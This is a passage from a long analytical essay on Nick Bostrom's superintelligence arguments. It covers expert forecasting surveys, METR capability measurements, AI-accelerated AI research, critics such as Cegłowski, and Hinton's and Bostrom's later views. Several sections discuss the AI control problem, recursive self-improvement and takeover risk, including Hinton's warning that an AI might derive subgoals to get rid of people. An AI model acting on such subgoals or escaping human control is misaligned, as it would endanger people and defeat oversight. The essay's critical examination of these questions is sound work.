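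Bostrom ended by arguing that people should solve the control problem "in advance." Making a superintelligence is very hard, he said, and making a safe one is an additional challenge. The danger is that somebody will meet the first challenge without the second. His argument applies whenever superintelligence arrives, though it assumes that useful work is possible before anyone knows how the machine will be designed. Bostrom granted that some parts of the solution might have to wait for those details, but he thought every part solved early would improve the odds of a good outcome. That seems right for general problems such as the smile example, but less certain for methods that depend on how a particular kind of system learns.

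### The survey behind "2040 or 2050"

The dates in the talk came from a questionnaire that Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller sent out in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). Respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They were also asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and within thirty years, after such a machine existed.

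| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% | Chance of superintelligence within 2 / 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% / 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% / 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% / 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% / 50% |
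| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% / 75% |

All years and percentages in the table are medians. Bostrom told the TED audience that he had surveyed "some of the world's leading A.I. experts." That description best fits the last group in the table, which supplied only 29 of the 170 replies. The largest group, with 72 replies, came from conferences for people committed to building general AI, and it gave the earliest median year for even odds. Bostrom's "2040 or 2050" was a fair summary, because he said the answer depended on the group. He changed the definition slightly, from "most human professions" to "almost any job," which is harder for a machine, so the experts might have given later dates for it.

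Müller and Bostrom left out of their averages anyone who ticked "never." This excluded only 4% of respondents on the 50% question but 16.5% on the 90% question, so the latter's median of 2075 is too early as a summary of what everyone thought. They also worried that sceptics would not reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, refused and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time." Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, which gave no sign that the missing experts expected later dates but were too few to settle much.

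The respondents were not especially good at predicting where progress would come from, either. They most often picked cognitive science as a likely contributor (48%), ahead of artificial neural networks (40%), just as neural networks were starting to dominate the field. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to "gauge the perception" among experts, not to obtain well-founded predictions.

In the last column of the table, the respondents put the chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI at only 10%, and the most-cited authors put it at 5%. Bostrom used the survey for the date of human-level AI, then told the audience that machines would probably "swoosh right by" without mentioning that the same experts thought a very fast transition unlikely. They gave superintelligence a 75% chance of arriving within thirty years of human-level AI, which is quick by historical standards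 but much longer than "a few moments."

The experts thought human-level AI was as likely as not by 2040 or 2050, but even sympathetic listeners misremembered this. In a post on the Future of Life Institute's website that May, Haas (2015) wrote that Bostrom expected superintelligence by then.

### Oren Etzioni's counter-survey

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, spoke at the same TED conference and told the audience that "AI won't exterminate us," according to IPG Media Lab (2015). The next year he did his own survey and published the results in MIT Technology Review as *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. AI2's *Oren Etzioni* dates the article 20 September 2016.

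Etzioni thought Müller and Bostrom had asked the wrong people. He wrote to the fellows of AAAI, the professional body that had held the 2009 panel, gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought we would achieve it. Eighty of the 193 replied. None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni added the last two groups and concluded that 92.5% of respondents thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

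Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered in the same magazine that November. They objected that "more than 25 years" is not the same as beyond the foreseeable horizon. Russell, a fellow, had chosen that answer, so his response was counted as evidence that experts were not worried, even though he had been warning about the problem for years. They also quoted Bostrom, whose case for concern did not depend on superintelligence being close, as saying he thought the surveys he cited put too little probability on late dates.

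Dafoe and Russell were right on the main point. Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, but his title was about whether it was a threat. On timing, the two surveys' results are mostly consistent. The most-cited authors in the earlier survey gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050 and only a 50% chance of superintelligence within thirty years after that, so most of them would probably have chosen "more than 25 years" as well. The main difference is that a quarter of Etzioni's fellows said never. He also had a better sample of senior AI researchers, with 80 replies against 29.

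### The forecasts and the fast finish in late 2026

The survey's first date, 2022, passed without a machine that could do most human professions, which is what people who gave it a 10% chance should have expected. In late 2023, Katja Grace, who had questioned part of Bostrom's formula for the intelligence explosion, led a much larger survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A year earlier the 50% date had been 2060. When Grace and her colleagues asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. The two questions sound nearly equivalent, so the gap of almost seventy years is a good reason not to rely on any one date, including Bostrom's. About 15% of those invited took part, though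 a commenter on the forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* thought this did not seriously undermine the main conclusions.

The opinions can now be compared with measurements. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. For each model, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from how long a task takes a person. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Horizons doubled every four months on METR's original chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the chart with tasks that take people far longer, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving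 rapidly*, 2026).

That is fast progress through the human range, but on a narrow set of tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that even a horizon of a full working day would not mean that AI could do every job, because most jobs involve other people and have no automatic test of success. The November work also included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The newest models had still improved at designing evaluations, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Bostrom's single line of intelligence from mouse to Witten does not describe this uneven progress well.

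His spacing on the line gets some limited support. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates how much harder tasks become for AI as they take people longer. Between about two and thirty minutes the difficulty hardly rises, so models that could do the shorter tasks soon managed the longer ones. This is a small, measured case of machines quickly crossing a range that looks wide to humans. Elsewhere the difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and going from thirty minutes to five hours is much harder than going from three minutes to thirty. The speed of the trend looks more solid than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varies the analysis in several ways and finds that the doubling time moves by less than 10%, while errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor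 of 2.3 either way.

How much AI speeds up AI research bears more directly on the intelligence explosion. METR studied this at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the finding: progress was roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) By crude accounting, at twice the earlier rate AI would supply between a quarter and a half of the total pace, which is short of Bostrom's crossover point, where the system does most of the improving itself. At three times the rate, AI's share could be past that point. Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in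 October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Mowshowitz took the result to mean that full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such extrapolations badly overestimate what AI does in ordinary work. He compared them with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their internal use of AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, METR's trend implied lengths 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. Some gap is to be expected, because real research tasks are messier than METR's, but Naam also found that the gap was growing. If he is right, the doubling time for software tasks is a poor guide to how soon AI could take over all of AI research, including choosing what to work on.

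## The New Yorker profile and its critics

Less than six weeks after the United Nations briefing, The New Yorker published a long profile of Bostrom by staff writer Raffi Khatchadourian. Khatchadourian's *The Doomsday Invention* (2015) appeared in the 23 November issue, but it was online by 16 November, when *Barbied Wire*, an issue of the newsletter NextDraft, linked to it. The magazine's website also gave it the headline *The Philosopher of Doomsday*. The profile has three parts. "Omens" covers Bostrom's background and his reasoning about extinction. "The Machines" covers the history of AI up to the book and the dispute over it. "Mission Control" follows Bostrom from his Oxford offices to a meeting at the Royal Society in London and includes a short account of Puerto Rico.

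### A transhumanist trained in analytic philosophy

Khatchadourian did not think *Superintelligence* was meant to be deeply original. Bostrom's contribution, he wrote, was to "impose the rigors of analytic philosophy on a messy corpus of ideas" that came from the margins of academic life. Many of those ideas had circulated among the Extropians, an online group of libertarian transhumanists who hoped to abolish death and colonise space with the help of superintelligent machines. Bostrom joined their discussions in 1996, while he was a graduate student in London. He learned rigour through his studies, where an adviser in Stockholm had filled the margins of his papers with the comment "not clear" and written little else.

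Bostrom hopes that Mars is lifeless. The universe contains billions of planets like Earth, many of them far older, yet nobody has seen a sign of another civilisation. At least one step between dead matter and a civilisation that spreads through space must therefore be extremely unlikely. If life had started separately on Mars, the early steps would look easy, and the unlikely one would more probably lie in humanity's future. Bostrom suspects the obstacle would be a technology that almost every civilisation discovers and almost none survives. Life on Mars would indeed make a future obstacle more likely, provided that advanced civilisations would be visible from Earth, but the argument doesn't identify the technology.

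At FHI, Khatchadourian persuaded a reluctant Bostrom to let him watch a discussion. Half a dozen people were trying to work out whether a continent-wide famine could set off political events that ended in extinction. If so, a merely catastrophic risk might deserve as much attention as an existential one. Khatchadourian sensed a belief at the institute that a few technically minded people, working in obscurity, might save the world.

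He also noticed a band around Bostrom's ankle with contact details for Alcor, a cryonics facility that will freeze his body when he dies, in the hope that someone can one day revive him. The band shows how much Bostrom wanted from technology. Bostrom described his transhumanist background as "gung-ho techno-cheerleading," and said he talked more about risks than benefits because it was more useful, for now, to describe the pitfalls.

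Joel Achenbach's article in The Washington Post on 27 December made Bostrom sound much stranger. The reprint, The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*, opens by naming him the "world's spookiest philosopher" and goes straight to a machine that makes paper clips, grows superintelligent without acquiring human values, and starts turning everything else into paper clips. Bostrom uses the paper clips as a cartoon example, like the smiles in his TED talk, but this opening makes it easy to mistake them for a prediction. Khatchadourian starts with the danger too, but he spends pages on where the ideas came from and quotes Bostrom's warning that many points in the book are "probably wrong."

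### The value of a tiny cut in extinction risk

Khatchadourian writes that Bostrom "believes that his work could dwarf the moral importance of anything else." Bostrom reasons that extinction would end all present lives and prevent all future ones, so the value of reducing the risk is the number of possible future lives multiplied by the reduction in probability.

Bostrom did the sum in a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. His cautious version ignores space travel and digital minds. If the Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ more lives. Now suppose someone lowers the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point:

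10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million.

The profile reports the bolder version, which counts digital minds spread through the reachable universe. Bostrom put their number at 10⁵² lives, allowed only a 1% chance that this was right, and considered a cut in risk of a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point:

10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

Bostrom wrote that this cut in risk was worth a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. A reader who could not reproduce his figure asked about it in the forum thread *Help me understand this expected value calculation*, and the answer was that Bostrom seemed to have understated his result by a factor of ten billion. Khatchadourian repeated the lower figure and made a bigger error by writing of "trillions of digital minds." The result depends almost entirely on the number of minds assumed at the start, and with one trillion,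 the same cut in risk would be worth a ten-billionth of a life.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes what is probably the most damaging objection in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, where he quotes the cautious version and challenges its treatment of cumulative risk. To last a billion years, humanity would have to survive not only this century but also the next ten million. If each century carries a 1% risk of extinction, humanity can expect to last about another hundred centuries, and taking Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point off this century's risk saves about a thousand lives, not a hundred million. The higher the continuing risk, the smaller the benefit, so believing that the world is very dangerous weakens the case for reducing this century's risk.

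The usual reply is that the danger may be temporary. If the risk drops almost to nothing once humanity has survived the invention of its most dangerous technologies, then surviving this century does secure a very long future. Bostrom thinks a well-designed superintelligence could help bring that about. But the risk would have to stay around one in ten million per century for the full hundred million lives, and nobody has much evidence about whether it would.

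### The critics in the profile

Khatchadourian observed that people who saw no problem with AI tended to work in the field. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, called it "ridiculous to talk about such things so early" because AI was "eons away." Oren Etzioni, who published his counter-survey the following year, conceded that the field would one day have to face deep philosophical questions. He had written a short paper on them decades before and decided they were too remote to think about productively. He said nobody responsible would predict "anything remotely like A.I. in the next five to ten years."

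The profile gives a reason to doubt such confidence. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that machines able to describe the content of a picture would need another cycle of basic research, lasting at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a system that wrote captions. Poggio dismissed it as making automatic associations without understanding, then wondered whether human intelligence might be the same thing, asking, "How do you decide?" Etzioni's forecast, whose ten years ended in 2025, has held up badly, and Feigenbaum's has held up even worse. By then hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots that could hold a conversation on almost any subject and write working software.

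Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon was more careful. He said researchers were very far from reproducing intelligence if it consists of a million separate tricks that evolution found one by one. If it comes from something like twenty-three general mechanisms working together, they might already have most of the pieces. He could not say which was true, but he no longer felt there were "gaping holes," as he had twenty-five years earlier.

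Stuart Russell answered critics who called superintelligence remote with a story from physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine." Leo Szilard read the remark in the papers the next day, went for a walk in irritation, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an expert's prediction of "never" can be overturned overnight, but not that this usually happens, and Khatchadourian notes that many promised breakthroughs in AI never came. Russell's other point is stronger because it doesn't depend on when superintelligence will arrive. Bostrom had described problems that would arise if people built it, and as far as Russell knew, "no one has proved why those are not real."

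Other researchers thought the subject distracted from the benefits and moral problems of existing AI. Bostrom feared that near-term concerns would crowd out long-term ones. Both fears depend on the two competing for the same people, money and attention. Newspaper space is limited, so they probably do compete for coverage. But Musk's $10 million was new money, and some of it paid for work on making ordinary systems more reliable.

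Jaron Lanier, a technology writer and Microsoft researcher, dismissed the debate. "This is not an honest conversation," he told Khatchadourian. He said people thought it was about technology when it was really about religion and coping with the human condition by imagining an end of days.

### Maciej Cegłowski's talk

In Zagreb on 29 October 2016, Cegłowski, a web developer, made the fullest case against the believers. People still share the text, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) summarised it for new readers in June. Cegłowski is funny, and he states Bostrom's position clearly before attacking it. He then argues from an "inside" view, which takes the reasoning on its merits, and an "outside" view, which looks at the people doing the reasoning.

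The inside arguments vary in quality. One of the best is that intelligence belongs to a whole civilisation as well as to single minds. Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make a chip. Bostrom's TED argument from apes to missiles has the same weakness. Cegłowski also pointed out that AI was succeeding by training fairly simple networks on large amounts of data, and that these networks contain no part a machine could keep tuning to make itself smarter. That was a fair objection in 2016, but it matters less now because AI systems speed up AI research by writing code and running experiments, so they can improve their successors without any such part.

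Some of Cegłowski's other arguments are weaker. He said that Stephen Hawking could not talk his cat into a carrier, so a brilliant machine might be unable to make people do what it wants. But Hawking could have asked someone to pick up the cat, and a machine could also ask people for help, in a language they understand. Cegłowski also argued that programmers who "can't even build a secure webcam" have no hope of building a safe superintelligence. If so, people have more reason to worry about one. Gray (2017) answered the talk point by point for MIRI in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*.

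For the outside view, Cegłowski asked his audience to imagine visitors in robes who argue brilliantly that a UFO is coming. He said a sensible person would not join them, even without being able to refute them. He thought AI risk looked similar, because its believers expect to build something like a god, hope for immortality (he counted four ways they might get it) and feel that time is short. He added, "And of course, they need money!" He also complained that multiplying enormous numbers by tiny probabilities makes poverty and malaria seem unimportant, and the calculation in Bostrom's 2013 paper can have that effect.

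Suspicion of this kind is reasonable when someone cannot check an argument. But the visitors' robes are grounds for suspicion only because groups like theirs have made many such predictions and been wrong every time. It is much less clear whether to judge predictions about AI by the record of failed prophecies or by that of scientists' warnings about new technology, some of which were correct. The idea also did not begin with people who wanted to live forever. Khatchadourian quotes Alan Turing, who said in 1951, long before there were any Extropians, that "we should have to expect the machines to take control." The religious motive explains at most part of the belief. Someone who hopes that superintelligence will save him from death has a reason to think it is coming soon, but also a reason to play down the chance that it will kill him.

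Cegłowski's own opening example also supports judging a worry on its merits rather than by the sort of person who holds it. Before the first atomic test, physicists used calculations to settle whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. He is right that nobody can do a comparable calculation for superintelligence, but that leaves the danger uncertain and doesn't show that it is imaginary.

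He ended with present harms, such as surveillance and the ways people use software to exploit each other. He said that neglecting these to focus on superintelligence was as if the physicists had worried only about igniting the atmosphere and forgotten that they were making nuclear weapons. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) returns to the religious comparison but makes a sharper political point. He argues that technology's "prophets" present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. That could accurately describe some companies whether or not the risk is real.

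### Geoffrey Hinton at the Royal Society, and since

Khatchadourian gives no date for the Royal Society meeting, but it took place between Musk's pledge in January 2015 and the announcement of the grants in July. He mentions that FHI was helping to evaluate applications for Musk's money, which is another reason to ask how open the competition was.

The audience was full of AI researchers, most of them not Bostrom's allies, and he began by reassuring them. He said it would be "tragic" if people never developed machine intelligence to its full capacity. A man objected that nobody could control even basic computer worms, so people could not expect to contain an advanced AI and would have to work with it or for it. Bostrom admitted he was "a little frustrated" because one camp thought the problem was hopeless, the other thought it would solve itself, and both concluded that there was no need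 to act now.

Geoffrey Hinton, a central figure in the development of deep learning who then worked at Google, gave the keynote. As the meeting ended, Khatchadourian heard him tell Bostrom that he did not expect AI for decades, "no sooner than 2070." Hinton added that he was in the hopeless camp, because he thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

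Khatchadourian asked Hinton afterwards whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared it to a child controlling its parents. He said a baby can control its mother because biology has wired her to respond, but otherwise less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. So Hinton already shared much of Bostrom's worry in 2015. He later changed his mind mainly about how soon machines would be smarter than people, and about what he should do. In May 2023 he left Google so that he could talk freely about the dangers, and said he no longer believed such machines were 30 to 50 years away. In 2025, drawing on the same example of a mother and baby, he proposed that developers try to give AI something like a mother's instincts.

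By 2026 Hinton was campaigning. He addressed a briefing for American senators on 16 September. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes his warning that an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people," which is close to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. In October he joined 400 scientists who wanted a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). The following month he shared the stage at the Hinton Lectures with Paul Christiano, one of the researchers on Bostrom's Puerto Rico slides. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) described their message as a three-year alarm about AI outsmarting human control.

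Hinton's record as a forecaster is mixed. In 2016 he said it was already time to stop training radiologists, and hospitals still need them. His change of view is useful evidence about timing, because he knows the technology well and had expected it to take much longer to develop. It is weaker evidence about control, because he was already as pessimistic about it in 2015 as he is now.

### The end of FHI and Bostrom's later position

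Oxford closed FHI in April 2024. According to the institute, the Faculty of Philosophy had stopped it from hiring and raising funds since 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025) reports that Bostrom called the closure "death by bureaucracy," and recalls that a racist email he had sent in the 1990s came to light in 2023. The hiring freeze began well before the email came to light. Critics enjoyed the irony that an institute for studying the future had, as *The Misfit Prodigy* puts it, failed to foresee "its own demise."

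Bostrom has since founded a non-profit, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. In 2025 he told a London newspaper, "It's all happening now." In a working paper that year he suggested developing human-level AI in companies whose shares people all over the world could buy, which is one way to put his common good principle into practice. He now writes on his website that superintelligence is "presumably not very far off," and that people could have used the years since his book to prepare but mostly spent them "on the couch munching potato chips."

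His most surprising later work is a paper on when to build it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and prefers that of a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering risky surgery. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure ageing. He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average. If medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, they could expect some 1,400 years. Launching at once, with a probability *x* that everyone dies immediately, then raises average life expectancy if

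(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. As in 2013, one very large number does most of the work. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the acceptable risk would fall to a third.

Bostrom then lets safety improve over time, so that waiting lowers the risk but more people die in the meantime. The best delay is longest when safety research makes slow but real progress. If progress is fast, a short wait is enough, and if there is hardly any, waiting gains little. In most of the cases he tries, the best delay is under ten years. He often favours reaching the capability quickly and pausing briefly before full use, partly because he assumes safety work will go fastest once researchers have the actual system to study. At TED he had wanted people to solve the control problem in advance.

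Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which is building the kind of AI the paper discusses, summarized its advice in *Import AI 445* (2026) as "we should go for it." In November, IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) highlighted the figure of 1,400 years, which is an assumption in the paper. Olle Häggström, a Swedish statistician who had once compared *Superintelligence* to Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI in *Full speed ahead*, and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. His description is a little unfair, because under the paper's model the best choice is sometimes to wait for years and, in the very worst cases, never to launch at all.

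The larger difficulty is that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people who already exist. Bostrom's 2013 calculation counts everyone who might ever live, and leads to nearly the opposite conclusion. At the present death rate, about 62 million people would die during a year's delay. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, that delay would be justified if it lowered the risk of extinction by as little as one in 160 million. In a reply in the comments on the paper, someone who appears to be Bostrom grants that counting only existing people is not the view he would "all-things-considered endorse." In a note at the top of the forum version, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse the question for future generations too, but left it for later work, "which might never get done."
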